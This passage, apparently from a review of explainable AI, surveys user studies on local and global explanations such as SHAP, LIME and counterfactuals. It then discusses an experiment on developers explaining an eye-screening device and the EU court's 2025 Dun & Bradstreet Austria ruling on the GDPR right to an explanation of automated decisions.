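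A larger and more recent experiment also found that felt understanding depended little on whether an explanation was local or global. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts from five explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME, in seven scenarios. Some charts came with a text that a language model had written from the chart. These texts raised felt understanding by 0.35 points and trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales, and the gains did not differ between local and global charts. People who had seen the fewest such explanations before gained the most.

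This result deserves more weight than the clusters in the heart-disease experiment, because Truss and colleagues registered their plan in advance and had more than twice as many participants. If lay readers found global charts much harder to follow, we might expect a written explanation to help them more with those. However, the comparison measures how much the added text helped, so people could still have understood one kind of chart better to begin with. Truss and colleagues also asked people only to rate their own understanding, and a fluent text can raise that rating even if the reader has learned nothing.

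### Feeling that you understand

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) measured how much people's sense of understanding a model can differ from their tested understanding. Psychologists call it the illusion of explanatory depth when people think they know how things such as bicycles and tides work until they have to explain them. Chromik and colleagues suspected that local explanations produce the same illusion about a model.

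Participants played private lenders on an imaginary lending website. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a risk of default predicted by a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees (here, 100). The table also gave a local explanation of each prediction. Red cells marked facts that raised the predicted risk and blue cells marked facts that lowered it, with the strength of the colour based on the SHAP value. Participants could load more requests and try out invented ones. They then wrote down how they thought the model worked, took a test, and saw their results. At each stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7, where 4 meant they thought they knew the relative importance of the features.

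Forty people, recruited through a university mailing list, did this on a video call with a moderator. Another 107 did it online on their own and also saw the predictions without explanations at the start.

| Average rating of own understanding | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
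| After the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. Six asked for the predicted risk of a new request, with five ranges to choose from, and two asked which of three requests had the highest or lowest risk. Someone who guessed would average about 1.9 correct answers (6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3). The moderated group averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66, so both had learned something about the model but answered only about a third of the questions correctly.

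The online group ended up less confident than they had been before seeing any explanations. Writing an account of the model hardly lowered their ratings but considerably lowered those of the moderated group, who spent longer writing (10.9 minutes compared with 6.7). Explaining something to yourself may reveal the gaps in your knowledge only if you make an effort.

Six participants thought aloud, and their comments show how the mistakes arose. Participants sometimes went wrong by turning a few striking cases into a general rule, such as that self-employed people in rural areas are a high risk, which ignored the effect of gender. They understood why the model had made a particular prediction but couldn't tell how typical that prediction was.

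Chromik and colleagues had no group with global explanations, so their results can't show that global explanations would have worked better. A random forest with 100 trees has no short set of rules to show people, and a bar chart of average SHAP values might also have created an illusion of understanding. They also didn't test anyone before showing the explanations, so some of the correct answers may have come from common sense about lending. The study does establish that people's high ratings of their own understanding are poor evidence that they can predict what a model will do. This applies to the ratings in the heart-disease experiment and to those Truss and colleagues collected.

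Global explanations can create the illusion too. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) gave 200 people four kinds of explanation of simple models, some local and some global. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it supported and another that it left open. They inferred global facts from local explanations and local facts from global ones. They most often drew unsupported conclusions from the explanations they understood best, which were feature importance and pictures of the model's decision boundary. People who drew such conclusions tended to be overconfident.

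Both mistakes are easy to make with the lender's tree. If the refused applicant learns that an income of 30,000 would have secured the loan, they may conclude that income matters most in the lender's decisions. But the tree checks debt first and refuses many people without checking their income. If the applicant instead learns that debt is the most important feature overall, they may conclude that they were refused because of their debts, even though these were acceptable.

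Explanations can also make a faulty system look more capable. *The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024) tested this with systems that answered questions about pictures. For half the items, the systems received the picture in black and white, but the 160 participants saw every picture in colour and didn't know about the difference. Half of the participants also read the system's reasons for each answer, such as a claim that the trees were green. These reasons should have helped people notice that the system couldn't recognise colours, but they generally made it seem more competent, whether or not it had received the picture in colour. All the explanations were local, so it remains unclear whether a general description of the system's abilities would have helped.

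### Noticing unfair treatment

An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't help people predict a model's outputs. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, studied whether explanations help people recognise unfairness. They trained a simple model on real data about defendants in Florida to predict who would reoffend. One version gave weight to race, and in the other they had largely removed this bias by adjusting the training data. They compared four styles of explanation:

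- influence (global): plus and minus signs that show how strongly each feature counts for or against a defendant
- demographic (global): for each characteristic, the percentage of people in the training data with the outcome that the model predicts
- sensitivity (local): the changes to a single feature that would have reversed the prediction
- case-based (local): the percentage of people with identical details who had the predicted outcome

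In September 2018, 160 US workers on the website Mechanical Turk each judged six cases with one explanation style and one version of the model, with 20 people per combination. They rated how fairly the software had made each prediction on a scale from 1 to 7. In two of the cases, the defendant's race could change the original model's prediction.

Participants rated those two cases as less fair than the other four, and the difference was larger with local explanations. This was clearest when comparing the sensitivity style with the influence style (*p* = 0.02). Two other comparisons between a local and a global style showed the same pattern less clearly (both *p* = 0.07). This makes sense because a sensitivity explanation of such a case names race directly. The influence explanation is the same for every defendant, so the reader has to work out whether this defendant was close enough to the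 boundary for race to matter.

The result qualifies the objection that a local explanation is a poor way to check for discrimination. A path through a tree may not reveal discrimination, but a counterfactual about race does if the reader sees the right case. In this test data, race could change the prediction for only 23 of 1,015 people. Dodge and colleagues made sure that everyone saw two such cases, but someone who read six randomly chosen cases would have only about a 13% chance of seeing any, since 1 − (992/1,015)⁶ ≈ 0.13. The influence explanation, by contrast, always includes the weight for race. A defendant whose prediction depended on race needs the local explanation, while an auditor with time for only six cases would do better with the global one.

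Global explanations in the influence style also made participants who already trusted machine learning even more confident that the predictions were fair (*p* = 0.01 compared with the case-based style), which is a risk if the model is biased. Case-based explanations tended to make predictions seem less fair, partly because the numbers were unconvincing. One participant objected that the software had compared a defendant with only 22 identical people, of whom little more than half had reoffended.

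These ratings measure judgement more than understanding. About a third of the participants considered the use of race fair or were neutral about it, and they did not rate the biased model as less fair than the corrected one. Someone who read that race changed the outcome and didn't mind may have understood the explanation as well as someone who objected. The participants were also neither judges nor defendants, and their answers had no legal consequences.

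### What people ask for

None of these experiments asked lay people to choose between a local and a global explanation. *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) came closer, but its evidence about users was second-hand, from interviews with 20 designers and other staff at IBM who worked on AI products and knew their users. The interviewers used cards with typical questions about an AI system and asked which ones users raised and which mattered most.

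Questions about why the system gave a particular output came up for every product and often ranked highest, especially after a surprising result. The informants also agreed that users with a background in AI or data analysis were more likely to seek global explanations. Both findings support the assumption about lay users. But the informants thought that global explanations helped people judge what a system could do and mattered to anyone responsible for checking its quality.

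Many of the users' questions about the whole model were also modest, such as which features mattered most or whether the system used a particular one. One informant couldn't imagine busy doctors stopping to read more about the AI, but thought they would probably want some confirmation of how it made decisions. If lay users seem uninterested in global explanations, they may be picturing a long technical document instead of two sentences. The interviews can't settle this, since all the informants worked for one company and described other people's needs.

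People also want different explanations at different times. Dodge and colleagues cite older work on expert systems by Wick and Thompson, who argued that people need to know how a system works while they are learning to use it, and later want reasons for particular outputs. IBM's informants described a similar change, from broad questions to very specific ones. A refused loan applicant will naturally ask about the refusal, but a week earlier might have preferred to know the lender's rules.

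The wording of a question can also favour either global or local explanations. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) studied what experts require from explanations under EU data protection law. Some respondents considered a global SHAP explanation completely unhelpful for understanding the decision, while most found a local one helpful to some degree. But a global explanation is bound to do badly when the question is about one decision, and these respondents were not lay readers.

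People who receive only local explanations sometimes ask for broader ones. Some of Chromik and colleagues' participants wanted the loan requests grouped into typical scenarios, in which the same combination of facts had a consistent effect. Two wanted to sort the table by SHAP value so that similar cases would appear together. These participants were asking for what researchers call regional explanations.

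One way to meet both needs is to give people both kinds of explanation. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer et al., 2025) tested this with 196 participants, who had to judge programs that read handwritten digits. One group of 100 saw a map of how certain a program was across the whole dataset, along with single digits that were easy or hard for the program. The other 96 saw only accuracy figures. This design can show whether the combination is better than accuracy figures alone, but it can't separate the effect of the map from that of the examples.

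To separate them, researchers would need to explain the same model to three groups of lay readers. One group would get a local text, another a global text that leaves out the patient's own rule, and the third both. Each reader would then predict what the model would do if the patient stopped drinking, and what it would do for a different patient. We might expect the local text to be enough for many questions about the first patient and the global text to be necessary for the second, but none of the experiments described here has tested this.

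## Developers write for nurses and patients: an experiment with 194 participants

In the experiments on lay readers, researchers who study explanations prepared the texts and charts. In an ordinary product, software developers may do this work, and they know how to run SHAP but may never have spoken to a patient about a diagnosis. In *Beyond SHAP and Anchors*, Abba Omar, Gilles and colleagues (2025) asked 124 graduate students to explain a medical device to the nurses who would use it or the patients whose eyes it would examine. The researchers judged only 2% of the explanations clear and accessible to those readers. A 2026 revision adds a second experiment, with 70 participants and stricter enforcement of the rules.

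### The device and the two explanations

The participants were students taking a course on software engineering and machine learning. Of these students, 63% had some experience of data science, from internships, research or jobs, and 51% had experience of software engineering. They had also been given 160 minutes of lectures on explanation and transparency, two readings and an 80-minute lab session. The teaching mentioned that different people need different explanations, but mostly covered technical methods such as LIME.

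The imaginary device was a smartphone with a special lens for photographing the retina. Its model uses the photograph and the patient's age and gender to rate diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by uncontrolled diabetes, from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). Nurses or volunteers would use it in mobile clinics and patients' homes. Participants received a trained neural network and a public set of photographs, to which the researchers had added invented ages and genders. They had about eight hours to produce web pages with two kinds of explanation:

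- a global one, with whatever outsiders might want to know about the product, the model or the data, as in a handbook or on a website
- an individual one, about a specific diagnosis, as on the device's screen or a printed handout

The individual explanation is local. "Global" is used more loosely here than usual, because it includes facts such as the model's accuracy, which shows how often the model is right but not how it arrives at its ratings.

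In the first experiment, participants chose whom to write for. For the individual explanation, 80% named medical professionals and 45% named patients, often naming both. In the second experiment, the researchers had participants write the global explanation for nurses or volunteers and the individual one for patients.

### Six policies that made no difference

Every participant in the first experiment had to follow either a short or a long version of a policy. The short version was one sentence from the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which calls for plain-language documentation and for explanations that are "clear, timely, and accessible". The long version added requirements, including evidence that the model was accurate, a description of possible misuse and, for untrained readers, language at an eighth-grade level (about age 13). Some participants also read that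 the purpose was to preserve people's dignity, some that it was to help people and AI work together, and some read no purpose. Combining the two lengths with these three variations made six conditions, with 17 to 26 people in each.

The researchers expected the longer policy to help. Several of them had also worked on an earlier, more hopeful project, in which Nahar, Rowlett and colleagues drafted explanation policies and tested them every week. That team concluded that even people with little experience of policy design could write meaningful policies in a moderate amount of time.

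But neither the length nor the purpose had a meaningful effect on what participants wrote, how well they complied or how good the explanations were. The experiment could have missed a modest effect, because the groups were small and some participants had compared their policies with one another. The long policy went to 57 people and the short one to 67. With groups of that size, if about 65% of people met a requirement, the rates for the two policies would have to differ by roughly 24 percentage points for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. On clear language, though, almost everyone failed under every policy, so it is hard to believe that any of them helped much.

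### What the participants wrote

Abba Omar and colleagues checked each solution against nine of the policy's requirements and recorded what it contained. They also read the explanations for problems that the checklist would miss. To prepare, they had interviewed regulators, medical professionals and people with diabetes, and had watched companies present similar devices at diabetes conferences.

| Content, first experiment | Share of participants |
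|---|---|
| **Global explanation** | |
| Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement | 79% |
| Make-up of the training data | 61% |
| Confusion matrix, a table of right and wrong ratings | 59% |
| What the model is for | 52% |
| Results for subgroups, such as men and women | 21% |
| Structure of the neural network | 6% |
| **Individual explanation** | |
| Picture marking parts of the photograph | 98% |
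| … made with Anchors | 63% |
| … made with LIME | 19% |
| … made with SHAP | 8% |

An invented example shows why the commonest items in the global explanations are of little use to a nurse. Suppose the device examines 100 people, 20 of whom have the disease. It correctly flags 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags 8 of the other 80. The confusion matrix has four numbers: 18 people correctly flagged, 2 missed, 8 wrongly flagged and 72 correctly cleared. The device is right in 90 cases out of 100. Cohen's kappa corrects this for agreement by luck:

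κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>)/(1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>),

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement, here 0.90, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement to expect by chance. The device flags 26% of people and 20% are ill, so *p*<sub>e</sub> is 0.26 × 0.20 + 0.74 × 0.80 = 0.644, and κ is about 0.72.

A data scientist can use that figure to compare two models, but a nurse with a worried patient needs to know that 8 of the 26 people flagged, or about 3 in 10, do not have the disease. To work this out from the confusion matrix, a reader must know which two numbers to use, and a matrix for five levels of severity has 25. Participant P16 gave readers unformatted accuracy figures and a confusion matrix without describing either. P19 tried to explain the network itself, with pictures of its layers and a technical description.

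The individual explanations had a similar fault. The most popular method was Anchors, partly because the teachers had used it as an example in the lab session. It looks for parts of an input that are almost enough on their own to determine the prediction, much like the probabilistic sufficient reasons that Bassan and colleagues studied. On a photograph of an eye, it marks patches of the retina. Many participants showed the marked photograph without explaining how to read it. A patient can't tell from it whether a marked patch is a bleeding blood vessel or a reflection, or what a rating of 2 means.

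Abba Omar and colleagues had expected a good individual explanation to contain little more than the rating in plain words, a warning that it might be wrong and help with deciding what to do next. In the invented example, that could be: "The photograph shows signs of damage to your retina. About 3 in 10 people with this result turn out to be healthy, so please have an eye doctor check." This doesn't explain how the model reached its rating, so it would fail as a local explanation by the standards of most reviews. End users tend to tell researchers that they don't want technical details and would rather know that a model is involved, what data it uses and whether an outside party has audited it. Much of that is information about the whole system, but not about its reasoning.

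The most common fault in the explanations was that participants wrote them as if for people like themselves. Most would have suited a data scientist, although only 3% of participants had named only technical readers. Three descriptions were broadly understandable. In one of the best, P3 compared the model to "a helpful friend who sorts out pictures".

The verdict would be stronger if nurses and patients had read the explanations. The researchers knew far more about eye screening than the students did, and acknowledge that this may have made them harsher than ordinary users. But they were almost certainly right about most of the 98%, since few patients would understand an unexplained confusion matrix. It is less certain whether working developers would do better. They might have a doctor to ask and more than eight hours, but many have had less teaching about explanation than these students.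 AI builders surveyed for the Mozilla Foundation's *AI Transparency in Practice* also found it hard to give different people suitable explanations, and the information they provided differed from what they would recommend.

### More compliance, little more clarity

The first experiment had weak enforcement, since participants assessed their own compliance and lost no marks for admitting that they had fallen short. The second experiment, which formed a seventh condition, placed more emphasis on enforcement and the threat of penalties. Compliance rose, and participants paid more attention to things beyond the model, such as what the patient should do next or how good a photograph the nurse had to take. Yet the explanations still contained too much jargon and too much information, and Abba Omar and colleagues describe the improvement as fairly incremental.

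Enforcement may not have caused even that. Participants in the second experiment also knew exactly whom they were writing for, and telling people to write for a patient may be enough to make some of them think of the next appointment. Randomly assigning both the readers and the level of enforcement would separate the two effects.

Enforcement can only correct problems that people notice, and the participants in the first experiment were poor judges of their own work. The developers of 31 solutions offered evidence that their explanations were clear and accessible, but the researchers agreed about only two. P81 considered the language "very plain and accessible" and mentioned that it explained the confusion matrix, but the researchers thought that the patients it was written for would not understand it. The researchers also rejected 55% of developers' claims that they had covered safeguards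 against misuse.

No participant offered a readability score as evidence of an eighth-grade reading level, although free tools calculate them. The usual formula for US school grades is

0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

A readability score would have caught the longest sentences, but a text can score well and still be hard to understand. "The kappa is high" has four words and five syllables, so its Flesch-Kincaid grade level is 0.39 × 4 + 11.8 × 1.25 − 15.59 ≈ 0.7, which is suitable for a six-year-old. A test on a few readers would have given better evidence, but participants rarely recognised that they might need one.

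In their written reflections, almost all of the developers said it was difficult to use plain language. P12 worried that simplifying would lose critical information. The developers rarely mentioned that they also did not know what a patient or nurse would want explained. Abba Omar and colleagues consider this lack of knowledge the underlying problem. They recommend teaching developers the way medical schools teach doctors, who practise on "standardized patients", people playing a patient from a script. They also suggest that policies name concrete techniques, such as interviewing users and testing explanations in controlled experiments.

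Language models might help as critics or as stand-ins for patients. The researchers used a model to check their own work. After labelling the solutions by hand, they had the model repeat the labelling for the requirements that called for most judgement, then looked into every disagreement and corrected 92 of 868 labels, or about 11%. This check is useful, but it can't reveal mistakes that the person and the model share. Language models have also written explanations from a chart or a set of SHAP values, in experiments by Truss and by Musicco and their colleagues. But a fluent account of SHAP values may still not be what a patient needs.

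### Do developers understand the explanations themselves?

The participants gave readers what a data scientist would expect to see, but even data scientists don't always understand it. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) interviewed six data scientists about problems they ran into at work. They then planted six such problems in a dataset about income and watched eleven other people from the same large technology company explore it.

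The data came from the 1994 US census, and the model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. Five participants saw SHAP charts. The other six had a generalised additive model, which can be read directly because it adds up one curve per feature. The pneumonia model with the odd result for asthma was of the same type. Both tools provided global charts, charts of single features and local explanations, and everyone received a printed tutorial.

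| Planted problem | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|
| A model trained on 1994 data may not work today | 10 |
| Local explanations of 20 errors are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| The average age, 38, stands in for missing ages, mostly hiding a data error among high earners | 4 |
| Two features contain the same information about education | 3 |
| Working hours are split into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
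| One kind of employer appears under three names | 1 |

Kaur and colleagues counted any expression of confusion or suspicion as noticing a problem. Even by this generous standard, participants found fewer than three of the six problems on average, yet they rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

In the third problem, for example, the researchers had replaced the real age with 38 for 10% of the people with high incomes. The model learned that being exactly 38 goes with a high income, so the chart had a spike at 38. A spike at one age should prompt people to check the data, but one participant remarked, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The chart was an accurate global explanation of age's effect on the model's predictions, and this participant used it to justify the error instead of detecting it.

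To see how common such reactions were, Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw the normal charts. The others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. People who saw the rearranged charts had less confidence in the model, which is reassuring. But they were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable and no more likely to voice suspicion of the data or the tool, and they rated the model no less ready for use. Across all conditions, only 18% rated its readiness low, and 14% were neutral. One person who had seen the rearranged charts wrote that it "makes actual sense" that being white, married and college-educated should predict a high income.

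People also read the additive model's charts more accurately and with less effort than the SHAP charts, which supports ante hoc explainability even for experts. The survey participants could not run their own analyses, as they would at work, so some errors might have come to light later. That doesn't excuse their high ratings for readiness, since they could have given lower ones.

Kaur and colleagues found less of this misplaced trust among more experienced data scientists. A follow-up, *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), suggests that experience brings other problems. The researchers observed 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists using SHAP on *Titanic* passenger records. The novices treated SHAP as the truth about the data. One wrongly recalled a chart as showing that men were more likely to survive, then took another explanation as confirmation.

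The experts began with their own hypotheses and used SHAP only to check them, if they used it at all. Several blamed SHAP for flaws in the data or the model, and only two correctly identified where the flaws lay. One expert hesitated, unsure whether a SHAP value of −0.86 was a slope. It is not, and the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues shows that the expert was right to be cautious.

In a quiz at the end, the novices answered 80.9% of the questions correctly and the experts 74.2%. With so few people and such varied scores, this gap could easily have arisen by chance, but the result counts against the idea that experts understand SHAP much better than novices. Experts liked dense charts that let them draw their own conclusions, such as partial dependence plots and tables of counterfactuals, while novices preferred simple bars. Both groups would count as "expert users" in most schemes that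 sort explanations by audience.

Better teaching might help. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), most of ten machine-learning practitioners could answer questions with a new explanation tool, though they struggled with background concepts such as how common each class is overall. The researchers argue that any such tool should include a well-designed tutorial. Kaur's participants also had a tutorial, based on the tools' standard documentation, so just providing one is not enough.

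### Who receives explanations in practice

Developers may write poorly for lay readers partly because they seldom write for them. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) describes interviews with about 20 data scientists who were not yet using explanation tools, and with about 30 people from some 20 organisations who were asked how their organisations used explanations. The most common users were the engineers and researchers who built the models. They wanted to check that a model had learned something sensible. Domain experts, such as loan officers and content moderators, came next. Of eight uses the paper lists as examples, five served engineers, three served domain experts and none served the people affected by the decisions.

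None of the people Bhatt and colleagues interviewed reported deploying global explanation methods, although some studied them in research. This does not fit the usual pairing of experts with global explanations and lay people with local ones. Bhatt and colleagues had concentrated on local methods because they thought these were typically the most relevant to end users, but they found engineers using them to debug. Their focus on local methods may have led interviewees to say less about global ones. Most of the organisations also belonged to one network, the Partnership on AI, so the finding may not hold everywhere.

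Interviewees also gave reasons for keeping explanations inside the organisation. Explanations often conflicted with the judgement of domain experts, sometimes because the model had picked up a coincidence in the data, and organisations preferred to discover these conflicts before customers did. Some explanations took too long to compute while a user waited. Realistic counterfactuals were hard to find, and detailed explanations could help an outsider reconstruct private data. Some executives promoted explanations as a matter of principle, but in places this had become a formality.

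There was still outside demand for explanations. Among the companies that had not yet adopted any tools, one wanted to give customers reasons for its underwriting decisions, and another needed explanations to answer complaints.

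## A refused phone contract and the right to an explanation in EU law

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused to enter into or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer because an automated credit assessment found the customer not creditworthy enough. The customer, called CK in the court papers, wanted to know how the company behind the assessment, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had reached that result. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) on what such an explanation must contain.

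Dun & Bradstreet had told CK a score and explained that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to tell her more. The company appealed, arguing that a trade secret protected the rest, and lost in October 2019. The Federal Administrative Court found that the explanation did not let CK understand how the company had calculated her score, and that the company had not properly justified withholding more. Dun & Bradstreet still told her nothing further, but the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, thought the company had done enough, so CK went to court again.

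The Administrative Court in Vienna now had to determine what exactly the company should disclose, and it appointed an expert to advise on this. The expert's minimum was:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

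An invented scorecard shows why she might need all four. Suppose the score is the average of the points for a customer's age, address and time at that address, each from 0 to 100, and the operator refuses anyone below 50. A customer with 40, 20 and 75 points gets

(40 + 20 + 75)/3 = 45.

"Equal weighting" describes this calculation correctly, but it would also be correct if she had received 90 points for everything. She needs the points to see that her address lowered her score the most, and the intervals to see whether being a year older would have helped.

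The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score. The list would help show whether the formula was the real one. Countless formulas produce a score of 45 for one customer, but a false formula would be unlikely to reproduce the scores of hundreds of other customers.

CK had good reason to want such a check, because the score Dun & Bradstreet gave her indicated a very good credit standing, while the profile behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. In February 2022, the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much she was entitled to know, whether she had to be able to verify what she was told, and what should happen if that information included trade secrets or other people's data.

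### What the Regulation says

Articles 13 and 14 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) require companies to tell people about certain automated decisions when obtaining their data, and Article 15 lets people request the same information later. This information must include "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the expected consequences for the person. Article 12 requires companies to present it concisely and in clear and plain language.

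The decisions in question are the ones Article 22 restricts, which are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Companies may make them if a contract requires it, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If they rely on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to give their own view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

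Only Recital 71 mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals, which form the preamble of an EU law, help courts interpret its articles but create no rights by themselves.

CK's case was further complicated because Dun & Bradstreet only supplied the assessment, while the phone operator refused the contract. The Court of Justice had suspended her case until it decided a similar one about the German credit agency SCHUFA. In December 2023, the court ruled in the SCHUFA case that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the company receiving the score relies heavily on it.

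### Does the Regulation cover single decisions?

Legal scholars disagreed about these provisions before the GDPR applied. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi distinguished explanations of "system functionality" from explanations of specific decisions. A credit agency explains its system's functionality by saying what types of data the system uses and how lenders may use the score. It explains a specific decision by saying which data it used in one customer's case and how much weight it gave each. This is close to the distinction between global and local explanations, except that functionality also includes the system's purpose and expected effects.

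They argued that the GDPR provided only a right to an explanation of how a system works, which they called a "right to be informed". Recital 71 did describe an explanation of an individual decision, but it wasn't binding, and they thought this was deliberate. A 2013 European Parliament report had proposed putting a right to such an explanation in the binding text, but the negotiators left it in the preamble.

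Wachter and colleagues also argued from timing. Companies have to provide the information in Articles 13 and 14 before they make a decision, when nobody can know the reasons for it yet. This argument was harder to apply to Article 15, because people can invoke it after a decision, and they admitted that its wording alone did not settle the matter. But they noted that it repeats the words of the other two articles, and that the phrase "envisaged consequences" refers to the future. A similar right had also existed since 1995, and in practice people had generally learned how a system worked but little about their own case.

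Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, replied that the two kinds of explanation are not easy to separate. A trained model normally gives the same output for the same input, so a complete explanation of the system, together with the person's data, also reveals the decision. For example, the three rules in the lender's decision tree and the three facts about the refused applicant are enough to work out the refusal. The applicant could even do this before applying, which also undermines the argument about timing. Wachter and colleagues had accepted this for simple models that a company discloses in full.

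The weak point of this reply is the word "complete". The weights of a neural network also determine every output, but an applicant could not use them. The global explanations that people can read are usually summaries, such as a bar chart of average SHAP values, and a summary may not show why the model refused a particular person. Selbst and Powles noted that a typical person may learn a good deal from the average importance of each feature, while an outlier may learn nothing.

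Selbst and Powles's legal argument deals with it better than their technical one. They argued that information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, who presumably has no technical training, and that this person must be able to use it, for example to judge whether they have a claim for discrimination. The outlier's bar chart fails this test, whatever one calls it. Selbst and Powles also pointed out that the word "meaningful" was new, as the 1995 law had required only "knowledge of the logic involved". They did not decide whether a company has to tailor its explanation to each person or may give general information that people can apply to themselves.

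### The Court's answer

The Court of Justice did not mention this debate, but its conclusion is much closer to that of Selbst and Powles. It found in Article 15 itself "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it produced for the person. It used Recital 71 to support this reading, which is a normal use of a recital. Its main reason was that people who don't understand why a decision was made cannot properly use their right to contest it.

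The judges also compared translations of the Regulation. Where the English text has "meaningful", the Dutch and Portuguese texts have words for "useful", the Romanian has "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish use words that convey importance. The English and German words can refer both to how valuable information is and to how easy it is to understand. The Court treated all these meanings as complementary, so an explanation must be both useful and intelligible.

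CK can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to obtain a particular result, such as her credit profile. This explanation is neither clearly global nor clearly local, because procedures and principles belong to the system as a whole, but the company has to explain how it applied them to her data. She has to be able to tell which of her data it used, and the company can't refuse to explain the system because it is complex.

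The Court ruled that a company cannot comply just by handing over a complex mathematical formula or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A text that let an expert follow all of a model's reasoning, as Guidotti and colleagues require for global interpretability, could still fall short of the law if it were the only explanation a customer received.

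The invented scorecard shows how different answers might fare. The last column is an interpretation of the judgment, since the Court assessed no sample texts.

| What the company tells the customer | Scope | Would it be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| "We gave your data equal weighting." | Global | No. It doesn't say which data the company used, and it fits any score. |
| The program code, or a log of every operation | Global or local | No. Hardly any customer could understand it. |
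| "You would have passed if your address had earned 35 points instead of 20." | Local | Perhaps. It is clear, but it doesn't mention that age also counted. |
| "We used your age, your address and how long you have lived there, and each counted equally. Your address scored lowest, with 20 points out of 100. With 35, you would have passed." | Both | Probably, though she may still ask how the company rates addresses. |

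The Court objected to "complex" formulas, but the average of three numbers is a simple one. A lender with a short scorecard could therefore probably include the calculation in its explanation, which would be an advantage of ante hoc explainability.

The words "actually applied" matter because of the contradiction in CK's case. If the refusal was based on a different profile from the one she received, she is entitled to see the profile that was used. Dun & Bradstreet must also explain how it obtained the real result and why that result differed from the one it gave her.

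These words could also be a problem for companies that explain a black box with a surrogate model. When the surrogate and the black box disagree about a customer, the surrogate's rules describe a procedure that the company didn't apply to her. The judgment doesn't discuss surrogates, so it is unclear how much approximation the law allows.

The court also did not say how a company can find out whether its customers understand an explanation. Companies may badly overestimate how well customers understand, since almost all of the students' explanations of an eye-screening device were unsuitable for nurses and patients.

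### What if her data had been different?

The Court suggested that, in a case like CK's, the Vienna court could find an explanation transparent and intelligible enough if the company tells her to what extent a change in her personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed such explanations in response to the GDPR in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, because they saw major legal and technical barriers to explaining how complex systems work internally. Two of the three had also been among the scholars who denied that the GDPR contained a right to explanation.

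Counterfactuals have the technical advantage that a company can test them by changing the input and running its model again. A counterfactual that passes this test is true of the model the company uses, even if that model is a neural network. Feature attributions are less suitable because many can't reliably show how changing an input would affect the output, as Bilodeau and colleagues proved.

A single counterfactual may still not be enough. On the invented scorecard, the customer needs 15 more points, and she could get them for her age, her address or the time she has lived there. A company that mentions only the last of these gives her useful advice but hides the role of her age and address, which she might want to challenge as unfair. The Court requires that she be able to tell which data the company used, which suggests that the company should explain more. It would be safer to list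 all the data first and then show what a change in each would have done.

The paragraph also doesn't make counterfactual explanations a requirement of EU law. It says that the Vienna court "could" find such information sufficient, and the formal ruling at the end of the judgment doesn't mention changed data.

### Who may examine a trade secret

Under Austrian law, people generally had no right of access to information if disclosing it would endanger a company's trade secrets. The Court found this rule incompatible with the GDPR, which requires authorities and courts to weigh trade secrets against the right of access in each case. The GDPR protects trade secrets, but according to its preamble, this protection should not lead a company to refuse a person all information.

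A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides and decides whether the person may see all of the information or only part of it.

This procedure creates a second audience with different needs. CK receives a short, plain explanation, while an authority can employ specialists to read the formula and test it on other customers' scores, as the expert in Vienna had wanted to do. Tomsett and colleagues call such specialists examiners, and they need technical detail that would be useless to most customers. The Court gave CK a way to have the explanation verified without giving her a general right to verify it herself. She has to trust the authority, but she no longer has to rely on the company's claims about what is secret.

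The Court of Justice interprets EU law and leaves the dispute to the national court, as stated in the press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). So the case went back to Vienna more than five years after the Austrian ruling in CK's favour, and the Administrative Court there has to decide what Dun & Bradstreet must do. The interpretation also binds other national courts that face a similar question.

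### Two more duties in the AI Act

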